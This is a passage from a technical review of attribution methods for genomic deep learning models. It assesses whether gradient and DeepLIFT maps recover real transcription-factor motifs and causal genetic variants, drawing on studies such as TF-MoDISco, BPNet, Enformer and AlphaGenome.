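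By default, the program requires at least 3 percent of windows to pass the threshold and lowers the threshold if fewer do. With 10,000 sequences of 200 bases and windows 21 bases wide, there are 1.8 million windows, so at least 54,000 pass even if every score is noise. Seqlets are therefore not evidence of a motif unless they form a coherent group.

TF-MoDISco groups seqlets by first comparing them quickly by the short, gapped patterns they contain, then comparing each one more carefully with its 500 nearest neighbours. Shrikumar and colleagues originally used correlation for the second comparison, but found that a single large score can dominate it. For example, the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) have a correlation of 0.98 with (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0), which matches them at only one position, but a correlation of 0.87 with (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1), which matches them at six. The program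 now uses a continuous version of the Jaccard similarity, which for two sets is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both.

Finally, a program called TOMTOM compares each discovered motif with known ones, for example from the public database JASPAR. With many comparisons, chance matches are likely. *BaGGLS* (Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues, 2026) used 755 human motifs from JASPAR's 2024 release. At a threshold of p < 0.05, a pattern unrelated to any of these would still match about 38 of them. A q-value corrects for this, and *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) uses q-values to measure how close each match is. But that study drew its list of relevant motifs from the best matches of all the methods it compared, keeping those with support in the literature, so it could not penalize any method for a motif that they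 all missed.

Even a good match may not identify the protein that binds the motif. *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs*, a study of enhancers in immune cells, warns that motifs within a protein family are very similar, so its assignments still need experimental confirmation. The protein an experiment tracks may also not bind DNA directly. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* found that the binding of YAP1 closely follows that of TEAD4, which fits earlier evidence that YAP1 attaches to DNA through TEAD4. A map for YAP1 could then correctly highlight a motif that TEAD4, not YAP1, binds directly.

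### BPNet and laboratory evidence

The best support for the procedure comes from BPNet, a convolutional network that Avsec and colleagues introduced in 2021. It predicts the total strength of a protein's binding signal and how that signal is distributed base by base along the sequence.

*JASPAR 2026* trained a separate BPNet on each of many human ChIP-seq datasets, computed DeepLIFT scores and ran TF-MoDISco on them. It merged the patterns found for each protein across datasets, then checked them against independent evidence from experiments outside the cell. This produced 353 patterns for 240 transcription factors. Such experiments help show whether the protein itself binds the motif, because they remove much of the cellular context that could make an unrelated sequence look bound. However, the number of patterns that passed this check doesn't show how often the procedure produces wrong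 ones. The patterns also came from DeepLIFT scores, and plain gradients might do worse.

*Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* applied similar models to mouse embryonic stem cells. A BPNet model trained on the binding of five proteins (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog, Klf4 and Zic3) returned the expected motif for each. A ChromBPNet model trained on accessibility returned all but Nanog's. The absence of Nanog's motif could be a failure of the model or the scores, or it could be correct if Nanog binds without doing much to open the DNA.

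### A motif search with plain gradients

Dey (2026), in *WTKO-CNN*, used the plain gradient to search for motifs. The data were ATAC-seq measurements of accessible DNA in normal mouse cells and in cells lacking one of three proteins, RelA, LSD1 or Ebf1. For each protein, Dey trained a small convolutional network with an attention layer to distinguish regions accessible only in normal cells from regions accessible only in cells lacking the protein. Each position's score was the largest absolute value among the derivatives of the class logit with respect to the four bases, without first subtracting the mean of those derivatives. Dey extracted the three highest-scoring positions in each test sequence, along with the bases around them, and clustered the resulting short sequences. Dey then used MEME to search for shared patterns in each cluster and TOMTOM to compare these patterns with known motifs.

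The results are biologically plausible. For Ebf1, the words yielded motifs of the EBF and RUNX protein families. For RelA, most matches belonged to the family that includes FOS and JUN.

Dey reports three controls. Dey kept chromosomes 6 and 7 out of training but also used them to choose the best training epoch, so the accuracies of 68 to 84 percent are probably a little too high. In a separate search based on the first-layer filters, Dey trained each network from five random starting points and kept patterns that recurred. The third control was HOMER, a program that looks for over-represented motifs without using a neural network. On the Ebf1 test chromosomes, HOMER found the RUNX1 motif in 44 percent of the knockout-only regions and 15 percent of the normal-only regions. It found the EBF2 motif in 5 percent and 23 percent, respectively.

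HOMER's results confirm that these motifs differ between the two classes, but are weaker evidence that the network uses them, since any procedure that takes enough words from the same sequences will pick up some copies of the motifs. It would be useful to compare the high-gradient words with words from random positions. If a seven-base motif occurs once in a 600-base sequence, a random 20-base word contains all of it with probability 14/581, or about 2.4 percent. Dey doesn't report what share of the high-gradient words contain the motif, but a much higher share would show that high gradients tend to fall on it.

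The cluster sizes can't replace it. One cluster in the Ebf1 data contains 6,312 of the 11,742 words, and Dey treats the whole cluster as RUNX-associated. MEME found a pattern in it containing the RUNX sequence TGTGGT, but the cluster's consensus, GGTCCCCGGGGGTTTTGGGG, doesn't include that sequence, so many of the words are probably not RUNX motifs. The suggestion that RUNX proteins compensate for the loss of Ebf1 therefore rests mainly on HOMER's counts.

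### Randomised controls for DNA

WTKO-CNN has no control with random weights, shuffled labels or shuffled sequences. Each would rule out a different explanation for a motif.

Repeating the analysis with random weights tests whether a motif's appearance depends on training. A random network still computes a fixed function of the sequence, and some short sequences activate its filters more strongly by chance. These get similar scores wherever they occur, so a clustering program could group them into a motif, which could then match a named motif in a database if the matching threshold is loose. If a motif appears with the trained weights but not with several sets of random ones, the network's design and the search procedure can't fully explain it.

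Shuffling the labels leaves the same common motifs and repeated elements in the training data, so a motif that also appears in the attribution maps of a network trained on shuffled labels may simply be frequent in the data. A motif that appears only with the true labels is probably associated with the class, though the association could be an artefact of the assay, since the true labels would contain that artefact too.

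Randomly shuffling the bases of a sequence tests whether the trained network's prediction depends on their order. The shuffle preserves the sequence's composition but destroys its motifs. If the network still predicts binding, composition is enough for that prediction. If the prediction falls, it depends on some kind of order, though perhaps only between neighbouring bases. For example, suppose a 200-base sequence has 60 Cs, 60 Gs and 30 places where a C comes directly before a G. A simple shuffle leaves an average of 18 such pairs. If the network only counted these pairs, its prediction would therefore change, and a researcher might mistakenly attribute the change to the loss of a motif.

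A dinucleotide shuffle avoids this mistake by preserving how often each base follows each other base. In the example, it keeps all 30 pairs, so the pair-counting network would make the same prediction. If the prediction falls anyway, the network must be using longer patterns or their positions. This test needs more than one shuffle because some shuffled copies will contain the motif again by chance. With equal base frequencies, a given six-base word appears on one strand or the other in about 9 percent of 200-base sequences.

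Standard tools can already use shuffled sequences, TF-MoDISco to set its threshold and DeepLIFT as baselines. But some recent studies that depend on gradients still omit controls with random weights or shuffled labels. In *Deep Sequence Model for Genome Wide Discovery* (2026), Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi trained a network to distinguish protein-coding DNA from DNA between genes, with 91.9 percent accuracy. They averaged the size of the gradient at each of 200 positions over 1,000 sequences and looked for "hot spots" above the 75th percentile. However, some positions lie above the 75th percentile of any set of scores, including those from a random network. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi link the peaks to reading frames and regulatory elements, but leave the comparison with annotated elements to future work.

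*AttnGen* (2026), by the same researchers, cites the randomisation results for image networks as a reason for concern. It tests a network that distinguishes human from worm DNA. Masking the bases with the largest gradients reduced the network's accuracy from 96.9 percent to near chance. This is evidence that the network relied on those positions, but not that they formed motifs, since the two genomes could also differ in composition.

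### Planted motifs

Researchers can avoid some of these ambiguities by planting motifs in generated sequences. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* uses 60,000 random sequences, a third with the motif of the protein ELF1, a third with that of SIX5 and a third with both. Only sequences with both count as positive. Motifs of two other proteins, AP1 and TAL1, appear in a random subset of all three groups. A convolutional network classified new sequences with 100 percent accuracy. Neither ELF1 nor SIX5 alone identifies a positive sequence, so the network must have used both. The AP1 and TAL1 motifs act as decoys, because they are unrelated to the class but a map that marked every recognisable motif would highlight them.

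Lemanczyk and colleagues used a harder pattern, the motif of the protein REST, which has two halves in a fixed order at a fixed spacing. They planted it in random 500-base sequences and trained five shallow convolutional networks. On average, the networks ranked a positive sequence above a negative one 91 percent of the time. They then computed Integrated Gradients maps with an all-zero baseline.

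Their next step, unlike TF-MoDISco's, was to use a program called FIMO to find every stretch that resembled one of the 755 human motifs in JASPAR, with a threshold loose enough to let in many false matches. For each match, they averaged the absolute attribution scores of its bases. They also multiplied the averages of pairs of motifs to represent the two occurring together. This gave 1,500 candidate terms, including 745 pairs. They then ranked the terms by how much each helped to predict the class, using a regression that pushes most coefficients towards zero.

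Across 45 test datasets and five networks, the correct pair ranked in the top 20 in 82.7 percent of runs, and its two halves ranked there individually in 68.4 and 76.6 percent. A random ranking would put any given term there 1.3 percent of the time. The median rank was 4 for the pair and about 15 for each half, so the procedure usually ranked the pair above its halves, which is the correct order.

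It isn't clear how much the maps contributed to this success. FIMO had already found the motifs, and the regression had access to the classes. A regression on the FIMO matches alone, without attribution scores, might also have found the pair, but the article gives no figure for that comparison. A failure to find the pair is equally hard to interpret, because the network may not have learned it. Lemanczyk and colleagues state that their method cannot recover anything the network did not learn.

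The task also tends to be simpler in synthetic data with planted motifs than in a genome. Majdandzic and colleagues included the motifs of SP1 and MAX in synthetic sequences whose background had all four bases equally likely, so the motifs were almost the only clue to the class. In a genome, bound regions can also differ from unbound ones in base composition, in the motifs of other proteins and in their distance from genes.

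### An audit with real binding sites

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested attribution methods on real data for five transcription factors. They chose CTCF and MAX as easy cases with strong motifs. SP1 binds in GC-rich regions and TBP in AT-rich promoters, so they test whether a method finds the motif or only the base composition around it. GATA1 has a short, variable motif of about six bases.

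Zhou and colleagues applied five methods to each of three genomic foundation models, which are large networks first trained on unlabelled DNA and then adapted to a task. The models were DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3). The methods were DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the Categorical Jacobian. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions for randomly altered copies of the input. The Categorical Jacobian measures how altering one position changes the network's predictions of the bases at other positions.

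The methods agreed poorly. The highest average rank correlation between two methods' absolute scores across positions was 0.37, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME. The lowest was −0.02, for Integrated Gradients and the Categorical Jacobian. This low correlation is not very surprising, because the Categorical Jacobian concerns predictions of bases, while the other methods concern predictions of binding. Rank correlation over a whole sequence also gives a lot of weight to background positions, whose order may be mostly noise.

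Comparing only the top 20 positions gave better agreement. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had a Jaccard similarity of 0.49, which means they typically shared about two thirds of their top positions, and all the other pairs shared fewer. Zhou and colleagues interpret the 0.49 as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions, but Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared positions by the number of distinct positions in the two lists combined. Two lists of 20 that share 13 positions contain 27 distinct ones, which gives 0.48.

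For the deletion test, the researchers replaced bases with "N", the letter for an unknown base, in order of their scores. They measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability, where a lower area means a faster fall. For CTCF with NTv3, in silico mutagenesis produced the steepest fall, followed by LIME and Integrated Gradients, while DeepLIFT and the Categorical Jacobian produced the slowest. For most of the five factors, Integrated Gradients had the lowest area. For SP1 and TBP, every method had an area close to 1, so masking the top positions hardly affected the prediction.

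The last test compared the maps with binding sites from a database called UniBind. In each bound test sequence with a known site, the researchers found the stretch of the same length as the motif with the highest total score, and measured what fraction of it overlapped the site. These are the results for NTv3:

| Factor | Overlap with the annotated site |
|---|---|
| CTCF | Median above 0.5 for every method |
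| MAX, GATA1 | Medians mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 |
| SP1, TBP | Close to zero for most sequences, with every method |

The audit gives no figure for random maps, but one can estimate it. If a map picks a stretch of length $L$ at random from a sequence of length $N$, and the site isn't near an end, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{L}{N - L + 1}$$

For a 12-base motif, this is 0.06 in a 200-base sequence and 0.01 in a 1,000-base one. The maps for MAX and GATA1 therefore did much better than random, while those for SP1 and TBP may not have. Random stretches are a lenient standard, however, because Zhou and colleagues centred each sequence on the peak of the binding signal, and binding sites tend to lie near these peaks. Always choosing the middle of the sequence, without using a network, could also beat a random choice.

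### Are the maps or the models at fault?

The failures on SP1 and TBP have two possible explanations. The models may use the motif and the maps miss it, or the models may have learned to predict binding in some other way, in which case a faithful map should leave the motif out.

In the audit's dataset, 41 percent of the sequences for CTCF have an annotated site, compared with 11 percent for SP1 and 5 percent for TBP. Suppose that half of all the sequences are bound and that only bound ones have annotated sites. A model that predicted binding for every sequence with an annotated site and for no others would be right about all of those sequences and all the unbound ones. The table compares its accuracy with that of NTv3.

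| Factor | Sequences with an annotated site | Accuracy from the sites alone | Accuracy of NTv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 41% | 91% | 95% |
| GATA1 | 35% | 85% | 94% |
| MAX | 26% | 76% | 89% |
| SP1 | 11% | 61% | 87% |
| TBP | 5% | 55% | 85% |

On these assumptions, NTv3 could have got most of its accuracy on CTCF from the annotated sites, but for SP1 and TBP it must have used a lot of other information. The overlap between maps and sites falls in roughly the same order. Sequence composition is an obvious candidate for the other information, because Zhou and colleagues matched the unbound sequences to the bound ones by chromosome and length but don't mention matching GC content. NTv3 may also have used the motifs of neighbouring proteins, or copies of the protein's own motif that UniBind doesn't list.

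The deletion results complicate this explanation, because masking the top positions hardly changed the prediction for SP1 and TBP in the audit. If a model relied on composition and the map showed this faithfully, masking those positions should lower the prediction. For example, the GC-content network from the earlier examples has a logit of $20g - 10$. If an N counts as neither G nor C, masking 20 of the 120 Gs and Cs in a 200-base sequence lowers that network's logit from 2 to 0 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.5.

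This could mean that the maps were wrong, but the test's handling of signs might also be responsible. With shuffled copies as the baseline, Integrated Gradients again scores each G or C at 0.04 and each A or T at −0.06. If the scores are ranked by absolute value, the As and Ts come first, and masking all 80 of them leaves the logit at 2, so a correct map would fail the test. Zhou and colleagues took absolute values when they compared the methods with each other. If they also used absolute values to order the deletions, this may explain some of the failures.

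Masking with "N" also produces unnatural inputs. A model's response to a long run of Ns depends on how its developers encoded the letter and how often it occurred in training. The model might keep predicting binding regardless of which bases the map ranked highest.

Attribution has found SP1's motif in other models. *ChromBPNet* applied TF-MoDISco to networks trained on accessibility in five human cell lines and obtained between 41 and 60 motifs for each, including those of SP1 and CTCF. This test is less demanding than the audit's, because a motif needs only a hundred or so seqlets from all of a cell line's accessible regions to be listed. The maps could therefore miss it in most of the sequences that contain it. Still, a general inability to show SP1's motif is unlikely to explain the audit's result.

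A comparison of two models also suggests that the choice of model matters. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* applied DeepLIFT to bpAI-TAC, which predicts accessibility in immune cells at fine resolution, and to an earlier model, AI-TAC. On 1,082 sequences, bpAI-TAC's maps showed clear motifs that were partly or wholly missing from AI-TAC's, and 23 groups of motifs were significantly more common in bpAI-TAC's maps. The method and the sequences were the same, so the difference came from the networks. The researchers had chosen sequences that bpAI-TAC predicted better, so it is plausible that AI-TAC had not learned the missing motifs.

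This evidence suggests that the failures on SP1 and TBP come at least partly from the models. Two experiments could show how much. One is to retrain the models with unbound sequences of matching GC content, as *Tangermeme* did when training BPNet on the proteins E2F3 and MYC. If the SP1 sites then appeared in the maps, the original models had probably relied on GC content. The other is to change the sequence at each annotated site and run the original model again. If the prediction stayed the same, leaving the site out of the map was correct.

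These two failures were also measured on far fewer sequences than the audit's 88,818 annotated sequences. That total includes training data, and SP1 and TBP account for less than 5 percent of it. If their shares are the same in the test set, the overlap results come from about 56 sequences for SP1 and 77 for TBP.

The quality of the reference sites matters too. Zhou and colleagues describe UniBind's sites as experimentally validated, but they don't explain how the database locates a site within a bound region. If it searches for known motifs, it will tend to miss weak or unusual sites. A map that highlighted one of these would count as wrong even if the protein binds there.

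The audit doesn't test plain gradient maps, and its three models are all foundation models rather than ordinary convolutional networks trained only on binding data. So its results aren't direct evidence against a search like WTKO-CNN's or a BPNet motif. They do show that good maps for CTCF are a poor guide to how well the same method and model will work on another protein.

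## Do attribution maps pick out the genetic variants that matter?

A map can highlight the right motif and still give the wrong effect for a variant inside it. Scoring a variant requires knowing how the prediction changes when one particular base replaces another. In silico mutagenesis calculates this change exactly, while a gradient can only estimate it.

### The gradient as a shortcut

Suppose a sequence $x$ has base $a$ at some position and a variant replaces it with base $b$. In one-hot encoding, the new sequence $x'$ differs from the old one in two numbers. The entry for $a$ falls from 1 to 0, and the entry for $b$ rises from 0 to 1. If $G_a$ and $G_b$ are the derivatives of the output $f$ with respect to those entries, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

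$$f(x') - f(x) \approx G_b(x) - G_a(x)$$

The score of a variant is therefore the new base's gradient minus the old base's, and off-simplex noise cancels in the subtraction. The exact change is the average of the same difference along the straight line from the old sequence to the new one:

$$f(x') - f(x) = \int_0^1 \big[G_b - G_a\big]\big(x + \alpha(x'-x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The shortcut uses only the value at the start of the line, so it can go wrong if the difference changes along the way.

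Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, measured how much time the gradient saves. For ten sequences of 20,000 bases, full mutagenesis took 6,127 seconds and the gradient took 0.75 seconds. The gradient saves little time for a single variant, because mutagenesis then needs only two runs of the network, one for each version of the sequence.

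Gradients can badly misestimate a substitution's effect when they are taken of the probability instead of the logit. Suppose a substitution lowers the logit from 5 to 1, and the logit is linear between the two sequences. The probability falls from 0.99 to 0.73, a drop of 0.26. But the sigmoid's slope at a logit of 5 is only 0.0066, so the gradient of the probability predicts a drop of 4 × 0.0066, or 0.03. For the reverse substitution, it predicts a rise of 0.79, which would take the probability well above 1. The gradient of the logit gives the correct change of 4 in both directions.

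Taking the gradient of the logit doesn't help when motifs are redundant, because the logit itself is then flat, as in the earlier example of two inputs that can replace each other. Suppose two binding sites have strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, and the logit is 1 plus four times their sum, with the sum capped at 1. The logit is 5 and the gradient is zero for both sites, but a variant that destroys the stronger site lowers the logit to 3.4. In silico mutagenesis detects this change, but it would also miss the loss of a site that the other could fully replace.

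Gradients can also miss variants that create a motif. Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(m - 4.5)$, where $m$ is the number of bases that match a six-base motif. With four matches, the unit is inactive and its gradient is zero, so the gradient predicts no change from a variant that adds a fifth match. That variant actually raises the output to 0.5. With six matches, the gradient correctly predicts that losing one will lower the output by 1. Gradients may therefore be better at finding variants that damage a motif than variants that create one.

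*Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* derives the same shortcut for RNA and adapts Integrated Gradients as a more sophisticated substitute.

### How close the shortcut comes

Sasse and colleagues compared the two calculations on a network that predicts how accessible a 251-base sequence is in 81 types of mouse immune cell. They used 9,158 sequences from a chromosome held out of training. The gradient estimates and the mutagenesis scores had an average correlation of 0.7, and 87 percent of the maps had a correlation of at least 0.6. The plain gradient, without the subtraction, agreed less well with the mutagenesis scores.

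With a correlation of 0.7, a straight-line fit to the gradient estimates would account for about half of the variation in the mutagenesis scores. Sasse and colleagues defend the approximation by comparing it with the effect of retraining. When they trained the same design from different random weights, the mutagenesis scores of two networks had an average correlation of only 0.58. The approximation's error was therefore smaller than the disagreement between equally legitimate networks. This is a fair defence for a biologist who would accept either network, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know why a particular network made its prediction, because the other network's scores are irrelevant to that question.

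The agreement also varied during training, peaking at 0.85 in the seventh pass through the data and falling to 0.71 by the eleventh, when the network predicted new sequences best. Networks trained on a small fraction of the data also showed higher agreement than the full network, although they predicted worse. The researchers suggest that networks learn simple additive effects first and interactions between bases later. If so, learning these interactions improves a network's predictions but makes its gradient a poorer guide to the effects of substitutions.

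Of the design variations the researchers tested, using ReLUs throughout instead of the standard version's smooth alternative gave the lowest agreement, 0.61, without making the predictions worse. This fits the problem of inactive units, though they tested only a dozen variations on one kind of network.

### Testing variants against biology

Agreement with in silico mutagenesis is evidence only about the network. Biologists mostly use two kinds of evidence to find out whether a variant has an effect in a cell.

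A reporter assay places a stretch of DNA next to a gene whose activity is easy to measure. Researchers can compare two versions that differ at one base, so the assay tests cause and effect directly. But it tests the DNA outside its normal surroundings, so a variant's effect in the assay may differ from its usual effect. In *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*, Salomon, Deng and colleagues (2026) designed an assay of more than 46,000 variants in human neurons and obtained usable measurements for about 39,000. Only 2.6 percent had a significant effect.

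Because so few variants have an effect, false positives are a serious problem. If 2.6 percent of variants have an effect, and a score flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, only about 18 percent of the flagged variants would have an effect. The true share of variants with an effect is uncertain, because an assay misses some small effects and Salomon and colleagues chose most of their rare variants using a network's predictions. Even so, a map that highlights a known functional variant may also highlight many others that do nothing.

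The second kind of evidence comes from differences between people. Carriers of an expression-associated variant tend to have a higher or lower level of a gene's RNA. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so nearby variants tend to occur together. Because of this correlation, called linkage disequilibrium, a variant can be associated with a gene's RNA level without affecting it.

Suppose variant A raises a gene's expression by 1 unit per copy, and variant B, a few hundred bases away, has no effect. If the two are equally common and have a correlation of 0.9, average expression rises by 0.9 units with each copy of B. A network trained to predict expression from people's variants can therefore rely on B, particularly if nobody measured A. A faithful map would then give B a high score, even though editing B in a cell would not change expression. Researchers use statistical fine-mapping to look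 for the causal variant among its correlated neighbours, but they often can't narrow the candidates to one.

Most networks that take DNA sequences as input avoid this problem because they learn from differences between parts of a single reference genome. Their training data don't show which variants occur together in people, so their errors have other causes.

One such network is Enformer, which *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* introduced in 2021. It reads about 200,000 bases and predicts gene activity and thousands of other measurements. Its developers scored variants by subtracting the predictions for the two versions of the sequence. They compared these scores with reporter assays that had tested variants throughout several enhancers and promoters (a promoter is the stretch of DNA where a gene's transcription starts). *Current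 sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* later found Enformer useful for studying variants within a promoter, but its predicted effects were apparently not comparable between promoters. A single ranking of promoter variants from across the genome could therefore mislead, although the paper does not rule out that the assay caused some of the mismatch.

### Wrong directions across individuals

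Two studies in 2023 tested whether such networks can predict differences between people. Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, used genome sequences and measurements of gene expression in the brain from 839 people. Enformer predicted fairly well from the reference genome which genes were more active on average, with a correlation of 0.58 across genes. The researchers then gave it each person's sequence around a gene and compared the predictions with that person's measured expression.

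The average correlation across people between Enformer's predictions and actual expression was 0.01 over 6,825 genes. The predictions were significantly correlated with expression for 598 genes, but for 195 of these (33 percent) the correlation was negative, meaning Enformer tended to predict higher expression for people who had lower expression. Among 184 genes with a known causal variant, the correlation was negative for 43 percent.

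Sasse and colleagues used gradients and in silico mutagenesis to identify the variants behind Enformer's predictions. The sum of the single-variant scores approximated the predictions well for 95 percent of the genes they examined, and for most genes five or fewer variants were responsible. Where Enformer got the direction of expression differences between people wrong, nearly all of these variants had scores whose sign was opposite to their association with expression. The maps therefore seem to have correctly identified the variants that drove Enformer's predictions, even where those predictions were wrong.

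For the gene *DDX11*, predictions correlated with expression at 0.85, and mutagenesis singled out the same variant as fine-mapping, one that extends a repressive motif. But a map for a gene whose predicted direction is wrong, such as *GSTM3*, can single out a few variants just as clearly. Most of the variants behind the predictions lay outside any coherent motif in the map, which might have been a warning.

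Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, found the same problem in Enformer and three other networks. They used data from 421 people on 3,259 genes, where each gene had at least one known expression-associated variant. For all four networks, the correlations across people centred close to zero. Genes with strong associations had correlations further from zero, but these were no more likely to be positive.

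The networks' results were more consistent in the size of a gene's correlation than in its sign. Huang and colleagues infer that the networks often detect that a sequence contains an important variant but can't determine whether it raises or lowers expression. Different networks frequently predicted opposite directions for the same gene, so the gene itself was probably not unusually hard to predict. The position of a high score in an attribution map may therefore be more reliable than its sign.

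Using whole personal sequences also means the researchers don't need to know which variant is causal, because the sequence around the gene includes every single-base variant the person carries there.

### Newer models

*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind network that reads a million bases at a time. The network matched or beat the best other models on 25 of 26 tests of variant prediction. It scores a variant by comparing its predictions for the sequence with and without the variant, not by taking a gradient. For gene expression, the score is the log-fold change, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two predicted levels (*AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation*).

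Avsec and colleagues report correlations between predicted and measured effects both with and without their signs.

| Variants that probably affect | Signed correlation | Unsigned correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DNA accessibility | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Binding of the protein SPI1 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Gene expression | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The signed correlation can be high even if a model gets the sizes of effects wrong. For example, predicted effects of (2, 1, −1, −2) have a correlation of 0.8 with measured effects of (1, 2, −2, −1) because all the signs are right, but the correlation of the absolute values is −1. AlphaGenome's results for expression and binding therefore depend a good deal on getting the direction right, and they show much less ability to tell large effects from small ones. This is nearly the reverse of the 2023 pattern, but the tests differ. AlphaGenome's test used variants that were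 already likely causes and scored each one alone instead of comparing people's whole sequences.

AlphaGenome's developers use gradients to link enhancers to the genes they regulate, which can require searching hundreds of thousands of bases. But they interpret particular variants by running in silico mutagenesis on the sequence with and without the variant. One of their examples is an insertion found in leukaemia that raises the predicted expression of the gene *TAL1*, 7,500 bases away. Mutagenesis of the altered sequence shows a motif for the protein Myb. The insertion helps create this motif, so a map of the reference sequence alone could easily miss it.

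Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, tried to correct the wrong directions in Enformer's variant scores by training it further on people's own genomes. The resulting model, Variformer, was trained using blood samples from 670 people and about 300 genes. For comparison, they fitted a linear model for each gene, which predicts expression by adding up weights for nearby variants. Among variants with larger weights, the sign of Enformer's score matched the sign of the weight 60.2 percent of the time, compared with 97.4 percent for Variformer. Variformer also predicted expression in new people about as well as the linear models.

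On genes left out of training, however, the network trained on people's genomes did little better than Enformer, and training on about 11,000 genes didn't help. It had apparently learned facts about particular genes rather than general rules for how a variant alters expression. Training on people's genomes also reintroduces linkage disequilibrium, because the training data now reflect which variants occur together.

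One common variant near the gene *ZFP57* creates a better match for the motifs of several blood transcription factors. Variformer gave this variant a high score, while the linear model gave it no weight and gave weight to neighbouring variants that alter no motif. Drusinsky and colleagues found more generally that Variformer's top variants changed motifs more often than the linear model's. This suggests that using the sequence can help a model pick the right variant from a correlated group, but a changed motif doesn't prove that the variant has an effect.

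### Half a million variants and height

Some networks take a person's genetic variants as input instead of DNA sequence, with each variant coded as the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of its less common version. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks of this kind to predict height, adjusted for age and sex, from over half a million variants in about 300,000 British people. They compared plain saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, a method related to Integrated Gradients that samples points along the path. For each variant, they averaged the absolute score over the people in the test set.

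They made three comparisons:

- For recall, they planted 400 artificial variants and counted how many ranked in the top 1 percent. A hundred were additive, meaning that each copy counts equally. A hundred were dominant, so that one copy is enough, and a hundred were recessive, so that both copies are needed. The last hundred formed pairs that matter only in combination.
- For precision, they gave another network a decoy for every real variant, made by shuffling genotypes between people. Decoys have no relation to height, so the number of decoys among the top scores indicates how many real variants got there by chance.
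- For stability, they trained ten networks on the real variants and measured how much each variant's score varied.

The composite score is the geometric mean of the three results. The last row of the table is an ordinary association test, which covers one variant at a time.

| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Pairs | Precision | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
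| Saliency with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Association test | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |

DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP did almost exactly as well as Integrated Gradients. Plain saliency had the highest composite score, though its lead over the smoothed methods was small. It was also the most stable. Across the ten networks, a typical variant's score varied by 38 percent of its average, compared with 46 percent for Integrated Gradients.

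Reynolds and Pan attribute the gains from SmoothGrad to less noisy gradients, but these should have improved saliency too, and it hardly changed. The baseline is a likelier explanation. It consists of the most common genotype at each position, so with the other three methods anyone who has that genotype scores exactly zero for the variant, as a black pixel does with a black baseline. Only 10 to 14 percent of people carried a given planted dominant variant, so nearly everyone else contributed a zero to its average. SmoothGrad removes these zeros by adding noise to the genotypes. On this reading, Integrated Gradients measured a different quantity, which is how much a variant contributes to differences from a typical genotype.

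The result is weak evidence about maps of DNA sequences. These networks are fully connected, so every variant has its own weights, and the networks receive no information about the surrounding bases or the motifs they form. The inputs are also counts, not one-hot bases.

Nor do the planted variants test for causes. Reynolds and Pan generated them from the heights. For each person with standardised height $y$, they computed

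$$z = \rho\,y + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;e$$

where $e$ is random noise and $\rho$ the desired correlation, and then converted $z$ into 0, 1 or 2 copies. They adapted this recipe for the other kinds of effect. So height determined the variant, and changing the variant would do nothing to anyone's height. High recall shows that a method can find inputs associated with height that the network has learned to use.

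The researchers acknowledge that the planted variants also lack correlated neighbours like those of real variants, and the decoys don't make up for this. A real variant with no effect of its own can be associated with height through linkage disequilibrium, while its decoy has no association. Such a variant counts as a success in the precision of 0.92, so the share of true causes among the top scores could be much lower.

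Stability across retrained models doesn't help to find the causes either. Suppose variant A adds 1 centimetre per copy, variant B does nothing, and each person has as many copies of A as of B. A linear model can then divide the weight between A and B in any way without changing its predictions. Reynolds and Pan trained with a penalty on squared weights, which favours 0.5 each. Ten models retrained this way would all give B as much weight as A, and all ten maps would be faithful to their models. A benchmark for causes would have to simulate height from some of the variants and check whether the maps score those variants above their correlated neighbours.

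## Which experiments show that an input drives the prediction?

In the last example, each copy of variant B adds half a centimetre to the height the model predicts but has no effect on anyone's actual height. Establishing these two facts takes two different experiments. Changing B in the model's input and observing the prediction shows whether the model relies on B. Finding out whether B does anything in the body would require changing the DNA itself.

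### Removing a motif and inserting it

The simplest way to test whether a motif is necessary for a prediction is to overwrite it with other bases and see whether the prediction falls. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers insert it into sequences that lack it and see whether the prediction rises.

A single background sequence can mislead, because it may happen to contain something that works with the motif or against it. Koo and colleagues therefore average over many backgrounds, a method they call global importance analysis. The importance of a pattern $\phi$ is

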